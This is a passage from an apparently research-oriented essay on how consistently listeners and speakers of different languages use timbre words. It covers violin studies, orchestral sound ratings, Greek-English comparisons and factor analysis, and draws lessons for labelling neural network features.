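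Violinists nevertheless describe their instruments in much the same terms. In another study called *Perceptual evaluation of violins*, Saitis, Fritz and colleagues (2017) analysed what players in the two 2012 experiments had written about the violins. The 20 players in the first experiment gave 766 descriptions. The researchers sorted all the descriptions from both experiments into eight broad categories, including clarity, response and richness, which were shared by players of varied backgrounds. They take this as a sign that violinists perceive the physical behaviour of the instruments in similar ways. It could also mean that violinists have learned the same words but apply them to different violins, as the ratings suggest.

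This possibility matters for AI labellers because a language model can learn from text that "velvety" is close in meaning to "warm" and far from "strident", and can use these words in ways that violinists would accept. But knowing how the words relate to each other does not settle whether a word fits a particular sound, and the violinists mostly disagreed about that.

### Words that violinists use consistently

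In *Exploring violin sound quality*, Fritz, Blackwell and colleagues (2012) collected 61 words for violin sound and had violinists arrange them on a map, with words of similar meaning close together. The violinists placed many of the words consistently. Saitis and colleagues describe three main contrasts in the map: warm and mellow versus metallic and cold, bright and lively versus muted and dull, and even and soft versus brash and raspy.

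The researchers then altered violin sounds by computer, raising or lowering the level in five octave-wide frequency bands. Participants heard the sounds in pairs and said which was more bright, clear, harsh, nasal or good. Sounds became brighter and clearer with a moderate increase in the two highest bands, between 1,520 and 6,080 Hz. They became harsher with a strong increase between 1,520 and 3,040 Hz. For "nasal" and "good", the judgements differed from person to person.

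This study is the best evidence that listeners agree on what some violin words mean. The participants held no instrument and only had to compare two sounds at a time, which the researchers had altered in known ways. Under these conditions, three of the five words had a fairly stable meaning, but "good" and "nasal" did not. Disagreement about "good" is to be expected. Disagreement about "nasal" is more surprising, because the word seems as specific as "harsh" and a labeller would have no obvious reason to avoid it.

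The results also contradict an earlier proposal. Fritz explains in *Violin sound quality* that Dünnwald had measured a large range of violins and linked clarity to a weak response between 4,200 and 6,400 Hz, without testing this on listeners. But the listeners in this study found sounds clearer when there was more energy in the upper bands, which include most of that range. Dünnwald had good measurements and a plausible word for them, but got the relationship backwards for these listeners. Someone who labels a neural network feature from its recorded activity could easily make the same mistake.

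### Four words and 520 orchestral sounds

Violins sound similar to each other, and words may work better on more varied sounds. Researchers in Paris studied the words bright, warm, round and rough with sounds from a whole orchestra, starting with definitions. In *Investigating the Shared Meaning of Metaphorical Sound Attributes*, Rosi, Houix and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 French sound and music experts, then surveyed 51 people on which of the most common descriptions were relevant. They wrote a definition of each word that the experts broadly accepted, but the definitions relied heavily on other metaphors.

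*Uncovering the meaning of four semantic attributes of sound*, a poster on the interviews, gives early versions of the definitions. A warm sound is fairly low in pitch, has a soft attack (the start of the note) and gives a feeling of envelopment. A round sound is "full". These definitions don't explain what makes a sound enveloping or full. A bright sound has most of its energy in the high frequencies and is often high-pitched. This definition is more technical but less precise than it looks, because it mentions two properties that do not always occur together.

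Rosi, Arias Sarah and colleagues (2023), in *Shared mental representations underlie metaphorical sound concepts*, then tested how people apply the words. Their 24 participants were eight sound engineers, eight conductors and eight people with little or no musical training. The 520 sounds, all the note C at equal loudness, came from 22 instruments and covered seven octaves.

Rating 520 sounds on a numerical scale is tedious, and people use such scales differently. One person's 7 may be another's 5. The researchers therefore used best-worst scaling, in which people only make comparisons. For brightness, it works as follows:

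1. A participant listens to four sounds, A, B, C and D, and chooses the brightest and the least bright.
2. If the choices are A and D, the researchers learn the outcome of five of the six possible comparisons. A is brighter than B, C and D, and both B and C are brighter than D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown.
3. The participant continues with four other sounds. After 130 rounds, all 520 sounds have had a turn.
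4. Other participants hear the sounds in different combinations, and no pair appears together twice, so each sound meets new competitors.
5. An algorithm combines the comparisons from all eight people in a group and gives each sound a score. If A was brighter than B in one round and B was brighter than E in another, A probably belongs above E, even though nobody compared them.

The researchers then checked how often each person's comparisons matched the scores of their own group. The average was 86% for roughness, 82% for roundness, 80% for warmth and 77% for brightness. They put the figure for random answers at 50%. Agreement was significantly higher for roughness than for the other three words, and only just significantly higher for roundness than for brightness. The remaining differences could be due to chance. When people repeated some rounds, they gave the same answer in 82 to 87% of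 comparisons, depending on the group. They therefore matched their group's scores almost as often as their own earlier answers.

These percentages look much better than the violin results, but they overstate agreement because each person's answers count towards the group's scores. In a group of eight, they make up an eighth of the evidence. Suppose all eight people choose at random, and a sound's score is the number of times someone picked it as brightest minus the number of times someone picked it as least bright. By a rough calculation, people would still match their group's scores in about two-thirds of comparisons. The researchers' algorithm is more complicated, so the exact figure may differ, but the real baseline is probably well above 50%. This does not affect the order of the four words, since all of them get the same advantage.

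The sounds were also easier to tell apart than violins. They ranged in pitch from about 33 to 4,186 Hz and included unusual playing techniques, such as fluttering the tongue while blowing. People who would disagree about two good violins may well agree that a trombone played this way sounds rougher than a harp.

### "Bright" for engineers and for everyone else

The percentages compare each person's answers only with those of their own group, so they don't show differences between groups. To find these differences, Rosi and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's scores from acoustic measurements, then calculated how much each measurement contributed to the predictions.

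For the engineers, brightness depended mainly on the spectral centroid, the average frequency in a sound, weighted by strength:

$$\mu = \frac{f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 + \dots + f_H a_H}{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_H}$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_H$ are the frequencies that make up the sound, and $a_1$ to $a_H$ are their strengths. For a note made up of 200, 400 and 600 Hz, the centroid is about 333 Hz if the strengths are 3, 2 and 1, and about 467 Hz if they are 1, 2 and 3. The pitch is the same, but an engineer would probably call the second note brighter.

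The people without training tended to call a sound bright if it had a high pitch and little noise, and the spectral centroid was not the main factor for them. The conductors were closer to the engineers, but they also gave weight to pitch, attack and how widely the frequencies were spread. "Bright" therefore referred to different properties for different groups, and both of the main ones already appear in the experts' definition.

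The groups would agree about many sounds, because a higher note usually has a higher centroid. They would be more likely to disagree about a brassy trombone note with a low pitch but a lot of energy in the high frequencies. With only eight people per group, the exact mixture of properties behind each group's scores is uncertain. The model explained just over half of the variation in brightness scores for the conductors and the untrained group, compared with 70% for the engineers, so something else influenced what these two groups called bright.

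Roughness depended mainly on noise in all three groups, even though the engineers and conductors reported using "rough" much less often in their work than "bright". Frequent use evidently does not guarantee agreement. Rosi and colleagues suggest that it may even have caused the groups to differ on "bright", because professionals have turned that word into a technical term while everyone still understands "rough" in its ordinary sense. "Round" fits this explanation less well, since professionals also use it often but the groups understood it in much the same way.

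In *The metaphors of sound*, a doctoral thesis on the same four words, Rosi (2022) also notes that how clearly a word can be defined may not match how people hear it. "Bright" seems to be an example. A labeller looking for the most clearly defined or most often used word might choose "bright", but people agreed on it less than on "rough".

### Why averages look better than individuals

Many studies of timbre words, including comparisons between Greek and English listeners, report the average ratings of a group. These averages can be very stable even if any two people in the group barely agree, because an average becomes more reliable as the number of raters grows (the Spearman-Brown formula gives the amount).

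Suppose that the ratings of any two people correlate at $r$. A share $r$ of the variation in each person's ratings is then common to everyone, and the remaining $1 - r$ is personal. If the personal parts are unrelated, averaging over $k$ people leaves the common part as it was and reduces the personal part to $(1 - r)/k$. The reliability of the average is the common part as a share of what is left:

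$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1 - r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k - 1)r}$$

With $r = 0.10$, averaging over 41 people leaves the common part at 0.10 and shrinks the personal part from 0.90 to about 0.022. The reliability is 0.10 divided by 0.122, or 0.82, which is the expected correlation between the average of these 41 people and the average of another 41.

The table shows how reliability grows for three levels of agreement. The lowest is roughly the violinists' agreement on preference in the second experiment of 2012, and the highest is their agreement on richness when they all played the same eight notes.

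| Correlation between two people | 1 person | 5 people | 10 people | 41 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

In the 2015 violin study, average ratings of richness hid disagreement among the players. When they rated recordings of themselves, their agreement was only 0.02, yet their average ratings had the same violin at the top and the same one at the bottom as when they had played the instruments.

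### One labeller and one reader

Usually one person writes a feature label and one person at a time reads it, so the relevant figure is the correlation between two individuals, in the first column of the table. If ratings follow a bell curve, two people whose ratings have correlation $r$ would put a random pair of sounds in the same order with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$. This is 53% for a correlation of 0.10, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 60% for a correlation of 0.31.

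Averaging many labellers' judgements makes the labels more reliable, but each reader still interprets them individually. If individuals' judgements correlate at 0.10, a single reader's judgements correlate with the average of 41 labellers at $\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.82}$, or about 0.29. The reader would order 59% of pairs the same way as the panel, and even an infinitely large panel would raise this only to 60%. A language model may already resemble such a panel because it has learned from many people's writing. Its use of "rich" might be closer to the average than any single violinist's, but most violinists would still disagree with it about which violins are rich.

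These low figures come from experts comparing similar instruments, and they do not apply to every label. The orchestral sounds show that people can do considerably better when the differences are large and the word is well chosen. Which case applies to a label depends on its purpose. Picking out a feature's inputs from a random collection is more like comparing a fluttering trombone with a harp. Unnamed features probably need a harder reader test, in which the alternatives are inputs for similar features, and that is more like choosing between good violins.

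Agreement also depends on whether the labeller and the reader have the same background. An AI model trained on a lot of writing by sound engineers may write "bright" for a feature that responds to high-frequency energy. A reader without that background would probably look for high, clean notes. The label could mislead this reader even if it passed the repetition and convergence tests.

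## Whether timbre words keep their meaning in another language

Musicians who share a language learned its timbre words from similar teachers and books, so they may agree on a word only because they were taught to use it the same way. Speakers of different languages share less of that training. If Greek and English speakers call the same sounds rough, the word probably reflects something both groups hear.

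### Thirty adjectives in Greek and English

Zacharakis, Pastiadis and Reiss (2014) made this comparison in *An Interlanguage Study of Musical Timbre Semantic Dimensions and Their Acoustic Correlates*. They played 23 single notes at various pitches to 41 native speakers of Greek and 41 of English. According to Saitis and Weinzierl, the notes came from acoustic, electromechanical and electronic instruments. Each group used the same 30 adjectives, in its own language, to rate how much of each quality a sound had, for example from "not bright" to "bright".

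For each adjective, the researchers correlated the Greek and English ratings of the 23 sounds. The correlation was statistically significant for 25 of the 30 adjectives. It was 0.86 for "rounded" and 0.82 for "rough", the two qualities on which the French participants of Rosi and colleagues matched their groups most often. It was only 0.02 for "compact" and "empty" and −0.08 for "hollow", so the English ratings for these words did not help predict the Greek ones.

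With 23 sounds, a correlation of about 0.41 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but at that value the ratings in one language account for only 17% of the variation in the other. A sample this small can also miss a real relationship. The true correlation for "hollow" could plausibly be anything from about −0.48 to 0.34, so the two languages may use the word in weakly related ways.

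The failure of "hollow" is surprising because the word has a fairly specific use in English. Saitis and Weinzierl mention that clarinet notes typically sound hollow when every second harmonic is weak. Perhaps the Greek adjective lacks this musical sense, and the listeners had to guess from its everyday meaning. Or perhaps people within one language did not agree on the word, though they would have to disagree almost completely to explain the result. Even if any two listeners' ratings correlated at only 0.05, the averages of 41 people would be reliable enough for a perfect translation to produce a correlation of around 0.68 between the languages.

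A difference in hearing is an unlikely explanation. Saitis and Weinzierl report that when other Greek and English listeners judged how different the same sounds were, without using adjectives, the two groups organised the sounds in very similar ways.

### How universal the result is

Zacharakis and colleagues also sorted the adjectives into semantic dimensions, groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together. They found three in each language and called them luminance, texture and mass. The sounds' scores on the matching dimensions correlated at 0.66, 0.78 and 0.55, ignoring the sign. But the third English dimension correlated more strongly with the first Greek one, at 0.81, than with its Greek counterpart.

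Two dimensions can therefore have the same name without being the same quality. Squaring the correlations shows that the third Greek dimension accounts for about 30% of the variation in the third English one, while the first Greek dimension accounts for about 66% of it. Greek and English speakers may distinguish much the same range of sounds with their 30 adjectives as a whole, even if some individual words point in different directions, just as two maps can show the same town with their axes at different angles. A feature label usually contains only a few words, so it depends on the direction of each one.

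The researchers nevertheless saw the similarities as evidence that the meanings of timbre words are universal. Part of their case rests on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of scores have the same distribution, not whether the same sounds received the same scores. If English speakers gave a flute, an oboe and a cymbal scores of 1, 2 and 3, and Greek speakers gave them 3, 2 and 1, the test would find no difference, although the groups put the sounds in opposite orders. The test is also not very sensitive with 23 sounds per language. It detects a difference only if the share of sounds scoring below some point on the scale differs between the languages by about 40 percentage points.

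The choice of participants probably made the languages look more alike too. All the participants had musical training, and Greek musicians share much of their repertoire and equipment with English ones. Many have presumably seen the English words in software or reviews. Both languages are also European, so even perfect agreement between them could come from a common musical tradition.

The researchers also supplied the list of words, so a Greek expression with no English equivalent could not show up as a difference. *PolSeT* (Jasiński, 2026), a collection of Polish data, shows how much a list can leave out. When 60 Polish speakers described 11 sounds in their own words, they produced 1,901 descriptions and 701 different words or phrases. The most frequent, *strunowy* ("string-like"), was used only 46 times. For a second experiment, Jasiński selected eight pairs of opposites from the most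 frequent terms, giving priority to pairs that matched earlier research in other languages. This makes comparison easier but tends to remove the words that would be hardest to translate.

### German scales and French violinists

An earlier attempt to use translated timbre words in English was less successful. In 1974, von Bismarck published experiments in which German listeners rated artificial sounds on scales between opposite words. Four scales summed up most of the ratings: dull to sharp, compact to scattered, full to empty, and colourful to colourless. In *Verbal Attributes of Simultaneous Wind Instrument Timbres*, Kendall and Carterette (1993) tried eight of von Bismarck's scales on ten combinations of two wind instruments playing together, but the scales failed to distinguish the ten sounds.

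Kendall and Carterette got better results by changing just the format, so translation was not the only problem. They asked listeners how much of a single quality each sound had, instead of where it fell between two opposites. Opposites are hard to translate because languages pair their words differently. Von Bismarck paired dull with sharp, while Jasiński's Polish scales pair sharp with gentle and dull with resonant. A scale could therefore make little sense to listeners even if every word in it was translated correctly.

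Even in the new format, the ratings were only weakly related to how similar listeners found the sounds. For the second part of the study, Kendall and Carterette collected adjectives from an English-language textbook, Piston's *Orchestration*, and reduced them to 61 and then to 21 by having people tick the words that fitted the sounds. Ratings on the 21 adjectives matched perceived similarity more closely.

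This may mean that words already in use among English-speaking musicians work better than imported ones, but the evidence is weak. The raters had also changed, from non-musicians to musicians, and Saitis and Weinzierl think this probably contributed. Kendall and Carterette attribute the poor fit of von Bismarck's scales to the sounds, because the scales came from artificial tones and the new sounds were recordings of real instruments. It may still be relevant that "compact" and "empty", which belonged to two of von Bismarck's main pairs, were among the adjectives that later failed between Greek and English.

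A word can also have an apparently exact translation that speakers of the other language use in two different ways. "Nasal", for example, is spelled the same in English and French. Fritz repeated the violin listening test with French-speaking violinists and asked them to explain their answers. They were consistent about *clair*, the French for "clear", and associated it with more energy between 1.6 and 3.2 kHz, much as the English speakers had. But they split into two groups over *nasal*. More energy in the same range made a violin more nasal for one group and less nasal for the other.

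The French violinists fell into two groups over the meaning of *nasal*, and each group was highly consistent. One had in mind a twangy voice, and the other thought of nasal speech sounds or of a sound that seems to lack high frequencies. An average over all the French violinists could have hidden this split, because the two groups would have cancelled out and *nasal* would have seemed to have no stable meaning. The English speakers had also disagreed about "nasal", so the problem seems to exist within both languages.

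*Clair* also had two meanings, "rich in high frequencies" and "precise", but here the acoustic measurements did not distinguish them, perhaps because the violins with more high-frequency energy also sounded more precise. People who agreed on how *clair* each violin was might disagree about other sounds, such as a bright but blurred hiss. Similarly, a label for a network feature could pass the reader and transfer tests on a collection of sounds in which two properties occur together, then fail on a collection in which they occur separately.

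### Comparisons beyond Europe

Languages with less shared musical history provide a harder test. In *A cross-cultural study on timbre perception*, Iwamiya, Yamaga and Zhan (1996) gave Japanese and Chinese listeners rating scales with the same literal meanings. Sharpness worked the same way in both languages, and cleanness and potency differed slightly. The scale from unpleasant to pleasant differed much more. Chinese listeners' ratings on it were closely tied to sharpness, while Japanese listeners' ratings were independent of all three dimensions. The translation was correct, but the two groups liked different things. Labels that contain a judgement, such as "pleasant pad sounds", are probably poor candidates for translation.

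Two studies from 2026 compared Mandarin speakers with Western listeners and reached different conclusions. In *Consonance Shapes the Multisensory and Emotional Mappings of Musical Intervals*, Di Stefano, Ansani and colleagues had 146 English speakers and 64 Mandarin speakers rate pairs of piano notes on 23 scales, including rough to smooth and dark to bright. Both groups rated consonant pairs, which sound stable together, as smoother, warmer, rounder and brighter than dissonant ones.

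To test whether language mattered, the researchers fitted two statistical models for each scale, one that ignored language and one that let the ratings of each interval depend on it. They compared the models using AIC and BIC, two criteria that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. AIC's penalty is 2 per parameter, while BIC's is the natural logarithm of the number of observations, here $\ln 2520 \approx 7.8$. BIC, the stricter criterion, favoured the simpler model on all 23 scales, but AIC favoured the model with language on nine. Most likely, the languages differed a little on some scales but shared the main pattern.

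Bhatara, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Crossmodal correspondences between user interface sounds and material sensations*, found much larger differences. They tested 1,094 people in France, the United States and China on 30 short sounds like those household devices make. Participants heard a sound and chose between two labelled pictures, for example a rough and a smooth surface. The researchers found 11 reliable links between acoustic properties and these choices in France, 11 in the United States and only two in China, although China had the most participants.

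Only one link appeared in all three countries, where people were more likely to choose "smooth" for a rising melody than for a repeated note. Bhatara and colleagues estimate that a rising melody multiplied the odds of choosing "smooth" by about 4.1 in France, 3.4 in the United States and only 1.5 in China. Native speakers on the team confirmed that the words for rough and smooth can describe sounds in all three languages, so the Chinese participants did not lack the words. The researchers suspect that Mandarin speakers process pitch differently because pitch distinguishes words in their language.

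The results are compatible, because the studies varied different things. Di Stefano and colleagues compared consonant and dissonant notes, while most of the links Bhatara and colleagues found in the West concerned melody and pitch. But both groups in the piano study rated dissonant sounds as rougher, while dissonance had no significant effect on roughness in any of the three countries in the other study. Whether "rough" fits a dissonant sound apparently depends on the sound's other features as well as the listener's language.

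Neither study isolated timbre. Di Stefano and colleagues used a single piano, and the device sounds with a higher pitch nearly always had a higher spectral centroid too. The studies are still relevant because they show how people apply words borrowed from sight and touch to sounds in general, and most timbre words are borrowed from those senses. *From Prompting to Describing* (2026) found that 70 English speakers and 78 Korean speakers mentioned timbre about equally often when describing AI-generated music, but this does not show whether the two groups meant the same things by their words.

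### When the translation is at fault

Research on soundscapes, the everyday sounds of places, offers a way to detect poor translations. The standard questionnaire has eight English words that form a circle: pleasant, vibrant, eventful, chaotic, annoying, monotonous, uneventful and calm. Ratings on neighbouring words should rise and fall together, and ratings on opposite words should move in opposite directions. In *Soundscape descriptors in eighteen languages*, Aletta, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) checked whether the translated words still formed this circle. They had 706 people rate the same 27 London recordings, each in their own language.

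Twelve languages, including English, passed every step. French, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese kept the words in roughly the right order but did not fit the circle well enough. Malay (0.674) and Vietnamese (0.694) fell below the pass mark of 0.7 at the first step, which checks only the order.

The Malay result shows how hard it is to explain a failure. Malay and Indonesian are closely related, and their speakers can largely understand each other, yet the Indonesian translation scored 0.771 and passed every step. It seems unlikely that the two groups hear city noise in fundamentally different ways. The translators' choice of words is a better explanation, and chance may have played a part, since the scores were so close to the pass mark and there were only 33 Indonesian listeners.

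A word's meaning can also differ between places that share a language. In *Crossing the Linguistic Causeway*, Lam, Chieng and colleagues (2022) asked 66 people in Singapore and Malaysia to evaluate candidate Malay translations of the eight words. The two countries' evaluations differed only for the translation of "annoying". A label may therefore need checking with the people who will use it, even when it is in their language.

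Almost all the soundscape teams stopped looking for a single equivalent for each English word and used two or three words together. Aletta and colleagues also found that an inexact translation can be useful if its error is known. The Chinese words formed a circle, but some were in the wrong positions. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, the Chinese translation scored 0.879 before the researchers corrected for the measured positions and 0.990 afterwards.

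A simpler check is back-translation, in which a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates the text back into the original language. This catches outright mistakes, but Aletta and colleagues note that many scholars consider it insufficient on its own. "Bright" could come back from Polish as "bright" even if Polish listeners use their word for different sounds. The experiment that translated natural language autoencoders' descriptions into French has a similar limitation, because it tested the translations on a network, not on French speakers.

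### Missing words in other senses

If a language has no word for a quality, the quality may be hard to put into words, or the speakers may have had little reason to name it. English speakers, for example, are bad at naming odours. Majid and Burenhult tested whether this is true of everyone by studying the Jahai, nomadic hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula. According to Trott's *Effing the ineffable*, ten Jahai and ten American English speakers named 12 odours from scratch-and-sniff cards, and also named colours for comparison.

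The English speakers' answers were five times longer for odours than for colours, according to Medical Xpress (2015). They described cinnamon as spicy, sweet, smoky, edible, like wine and like potpourri, among other things. The Jahai named the smells fluently, although the samples were more familiar to the Americans. Each group had only ten people, but *Inter- and Intra-Species Communication of Emotion* summarises supporting evidence from the same region that the Semaq Beri, who are mobile hunter-gatherers, find odours considerably easier to name than the more settled Semelai do.

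Whether people have words for smells, then, seems to depend largely on their community. Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, extended the question to the other senses and tested the old assumption that sights and sounds are the easiest to describe. They found no ranking of the senses that held across languages, and concluded that cultural interests partly explain the differences. Aletta and colleagues note, for example, that sounds were easier to describe in Turkish than in English, and easier in English than in Malay. But the sense itself still mattered somewhat, because speakers of most languages described smells poorly.

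*The intentionality of smell* argues that the Jahai can name and classify smells, but that nobody can say what experiencing those smells is like. This philosophical objection matters little for a feature label, which only has to help a reader identify the right inputs, and the Jahai words come close to doing that.

These findings give some reason for optimism about unnamed features, since the lack of a word today does not prove that a feature cannot be named. They also give reason for caution. A Jahai child can learn an odour word by smelling what an adult smells while using it, and speakers can correct each other, as generations of them have had reasons to do. Most network features have never had a community that learned and corrected words for them in this way, and a label newly written by a model has no history of shared use.

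### Translating a feature label as a test

The transfer test could work as follows for a feature in an audio network. English speakers read the label and pick out the sounds that they think activate the feature. Greek speakers do the same with a translation. The researchers then compare both groups' choices with each other and with the feature's recorded activity. Four results are particularly informative:

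| What the readers choose | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both groups choose the right sounds | The label works in both languages, at least for these sounds |
| Both groups choose the same wrong sounds | The translation is good but the label is wrong |
| Each group agrees internally, but the groups choose different sounds | The word depends on local convention, or the translation is poor |
| Readers disagree within both groups | The wording is vague or has several meanings, as with "nasal" |

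If the groups choose different sounds, the researchers could try other translations. If a new translation leads both groups to the same sounds, the first was probably inaccurate. If several careful translations fail, the original word more likely depends on a convention that the second language lacks. The researchers could also test bilingual readers. If the same person chooses different sounds depending on the language of the label, the cause must be the wording rather than differences in how people hear.

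Researchers need each person's ratings to tell a vague timbre word from one with two clear meanings, but Jasiński points out that studies have often published only averages. The Polish collection contains every rating by 105 listeners, who heard five of the 18 sounds twice without being told. Their repeated ratings correlated at 0.65 on average. Anyone comparing Polish with another language can therefore estimate how much disagreement to expect from inconsistent listeners alone, before attributing any to translation.

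## How much of a sound a few descriptive dimensions can convey

Many timbre words overlap in meaning. If listeners who call a sound "deep" nearly always call it "thick" too, the second word adds little. Vocabulary size is therefore a poor guide to how many different sounds people can describe, and the number of semantic dimensions is a better one. Psychologists usually estimate this number with factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping ratings with a few underlying quantities called factors.

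### From thirty adjectives to three factors

Zacharakis, Pastiadis and colleagues (2011), in *An Investigation of Musical Timbre*, analysed ratings of 23 sounds on 30 adjectives by 41 Greek listeners, apparently the same people who appear in the later comparison with English speakers. The researchers averaged the listeners' ratings and calculated how strongly each pair of adjectives correlated across the sounds. Factor analysis then looks for a small number of factors that would produce these correlations. With three factors, the model is

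$$z_j = a_{j1}F_1 + a_{j2}F_2 + a_{j3}F_3 + U_j$$

Here $z_j$ is a sound's rating on adjective $j$, and $F_1$ to $F_3$ are the sound's scores on the three factors, which are the same for every adjective. The loadings $a_{j1}$ to $a_{j3}$ measure how closely the adjective follows each factor, and $U_j$ is the part of the rating specific to that adjective.

A loading works roughly like a correlation between an adjective and a factor. "Warm" had a loading of 0.79 on one factor, so the factor accounts for about 62% (0.79 squared) of the variation in warmth. Two adjectives that load on the same factor should correlate with each other. "Bright" and "deep" had loadings of −0.95 and 0.82 on another factor, and multiplying these gives an expected correlation of −0.78, so brighter sounds were generally less deep.

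The table shows the adjectives with the highest loadings. The signs only indicate which adjectives are opposed to each other.

| Adjectives and loadings | Name in 2011 | Later name |
|---|---|---|
| rich 0.99, full 0.85 | volume/wealth | mass |
| deep 0.82, thick 0.80, brilliant −0.89, bright −0.95 | brightness and density | luminance |
| rounded 0.90, soft 0.88, warm 0.79, sharp −0.78, harsh −0.86 | texture and temperature | texture |

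The three factors accounted for about 82% of the variation in the 13 adjectives that remained from an initial 30. The researchers first removed "empty", "distinct" and "nasal" because their correlations with many other adjectives were low, and later steps removed more words, including "hollow" and "metallic". This is a reasonable way to find what the words have in common, but it tends to discard words that would add a dimension, because a word that correlates with nothing else may be conveying something that no other word does. The 82% also refers to averages over 41 people, so it leaves out any disagreement between them.

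The listeners could add up to three words of their own for each sound. Only 37% of them added any, and four of the 36 extra words came from more than one person. Zacharakis and colleagues conclude that the list of 30 was adequate for these sounds. The same numbers would result if some listeners heard qualities missing from the list but had no shared word for them.

### Naming a factor

Factor analysis produces loadings, and researchers have to name the factors themselves. They look at the adjectives with the highest loadings on a factor and choose a term that seems to cover them. Labelling a network feature from its top-activating examples is much the same task and can go wrong in the same ways. For instance, the name of one Greek factor changed from "brightness and density" to "luminance". The newer name is simpler, but it no longer suggests that thick sounds score differently from thin,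 brilliant ones.

That omission matters in the comparison between languages. Saitis and Weinzierl, summarising the results for both groups, list "thick" under mass, whereas the Greek analysis of 2011 put it with "deep" in the factor that became luminance. This probably helps explain why the third English dimension matched the first Greek one better than it matched the Greek dimension with the same name, the opposite of what someone would expect from the names alone.

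Researchers also partly choose the factors' directions. They can rotate a set of factors without changing how well it reproduces the correlations. They usually prefer a rotation in which each adjective loads heavily on only a few factors, because the result is easier to name. The sparsity penalty in an SAE similarly favors describing each input with few features. Both preferences make the directions simpler to describe but don't guarantee that a word exists for each one.

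### Why studies find two, four or twenty dimensions

Von Bismarck's four German scales came from a 1974 attempt to measure timbre separately from pitch and loudness. He used steady synthetic tones and noises, adjusted them to equal loudness and gave all the tones the same pitch. He began with 69 pairs of opposite words and kept 30, partly by asking people which suited timbre. The four factors behind the scales explained more than 80% of the variation in the ratings, and the dull-to-sharp factor explained almost half.

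*Sharpness as an Attribute of the Timbre of Steady Sounds*, von Bismarck's companion paper, also reports that listeners could treat sharpness as a quantity, giving consistent results when they doubled, halved or directly compared it. The scale from soft to loud was harder to interpret. Although the sounds were equally loud, listeners still rated them differently on this scale. These ratings closely followed those on the scale from dull to sharp, so listeners were apparently using "loud" to mean something other than loudness.

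Reymore and Huron used a very different method in 2020 and arrived at 20 dimensions. As Reymore explains in *A Model of the Cognitive Linguistics of Musical Instrument Timbre Qualia*, they interviewed 23 musicians, who imagined 20 instruments and described their sounds. The descriptions yielded 77 categories, and 460 musicians then rated the same imagined instruments on them. According to *Instrument Qualia, Timbre Trait Profiles, and Semantic Orchestration Analysis*, they reduced the 77 categories to 20 using additional polls and principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis. The 20 include sparkling/brilliant and raspy/grainy, which resemble luminance and texture, but also nasal/reedy, hollow, woody, percussive and ringing/long decay.

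Some of these extra dimensions may describe the instrument rather than its sound. Someone who imagines a clarinet may call it woody because clarinets are made of wood. In a 2006 experiment with recorded notes, Disley and colleagues found a dimension running from metallic to wooden, and several listeners said they had used these words for the material they recognised. Reymore reports minimal differences between ratings of imagined and recorded sounds, which suggests that people imagine instruments accurately. But listeners can also recognise a recorded clarinet, so both sets of ratings may reflect what the instrument is made of.

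The 20 categories also overlap. *Beyond (the cave of) pitch/loudness-equalization*, a commentary on a later study that used them, describes them as redundant compared with the usual three or so dimensions. This redundancy is acceptable if the aim is to describe each instrument in detail, but it means the categories provide far less independent information than 20 unrelated ones would.

These studies and some others differ in almost everything that could affect the count:

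| Study | Sounds | Words | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Bismarck, 1974 | steady synthetic tones and noises | 30 pairs of opposites | 4 |
| Kendall and Carterette, 1993 | pairs of wind instruments playing together | 21 adjectives | 2 |
| Disley and colleagues, 2006 | 12 orchestral notes at one pitch | 15 adjectives | 4 |
| Zacharakis and colleagues, 2014 | 23 notes at various pitches | 30 adjectives | 3 |
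| Reymore and Huron, 2020 | 20 imagined instruments | 77 categories | 20 |

A study's sounds and rating scales limit the dimensions it can find. Von Bismarck's sounds did not change over time, so he could not have found a dimension for decay. Zacharakis and colleagues cite Pratt and Doak's 1976 study among those that found three dimensions, but Saitis and Weinzierl explain that its listeners rated the sounds on only three scales, so it could not have found a fourth. The agreement on "three or four" dimensions is therefore somewhat less impressive than it appears from the number of studies.

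The number of dimensions can vary with the task, even when the sounds are related. COMMA describes two studies by Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas of sounds made with FM synthesis, a method of generating electronic tones. When people created sounds to fit a given word and rated them, the ratings had five factors, including one for percussive sounds and one for "raw". When listeners rated 12 of those sounds, the ratings had only two factors. The researchers suggest that creating the sounds may have influenced the ratings, or that 12 sounds were too few to show all the differences.

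Familiarity with the music may also affect how many dimensions listeners perceive. Alluri and Toiviainen had Indian and Western non-musicians rate 200 very short excerpts of Indian and Western popular music on eight scales. The two groups' factors were highly similar, but a separate estimate gave more perceptual dimensions for music from the listeners' own culture. If this holds more widely, people who are new to a network's features might at first distinguish fewer qualities among them than the network does.

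### Comparing the words with what people hear

All of these counts come from words. Zacharakis, Pastiadis and Reiss (2015) tested whether luminance, texture and mass correspond to differences people hear when they aren't given adjectives. New groups of Greek and English listeners heard the same 23 sounds in pairs and judged how different the two sounds in each pair were.

The researchers analysed the judgements with multidimensional scaling, which arranges the sounds so that the distances between them match the judged differences as closely as possible. They used three dimensions for each language and compared each sound's position with its scores on the three semantic dimensions.

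Texture and luminance were the verbal dimensions most closely related to the perceptual dimensions in both languages. Texture correlated strongly with two of the three perceptual dimensions and, according to Saitis and Weinzierl, appeared to contribute to all of them. Mass did not correlate strongly with any. The words therefore captured much of what listeners heard, but the three verbal dimensions did not correspond one to one with the three perceptual ones. Knowing that a sound had a rough texture could narrow down its position on every perceptual dimension without determining it exactly.

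Listeners may pay little attention to mass when they compare sounds. But mass is based on words such as "rich" and "full", and the violinists' disagreement about "rich" suggests that people may instead hear the relevant differences but disagree about which ones these words describe. With the 12 FM sounds, however, mass correlated strongly with the main perceptual dimension. This does not necessarily contradict the 2015 result, because the FM analysis combined mass and low luminance in a single factor, and the correlation could have come from darkness.

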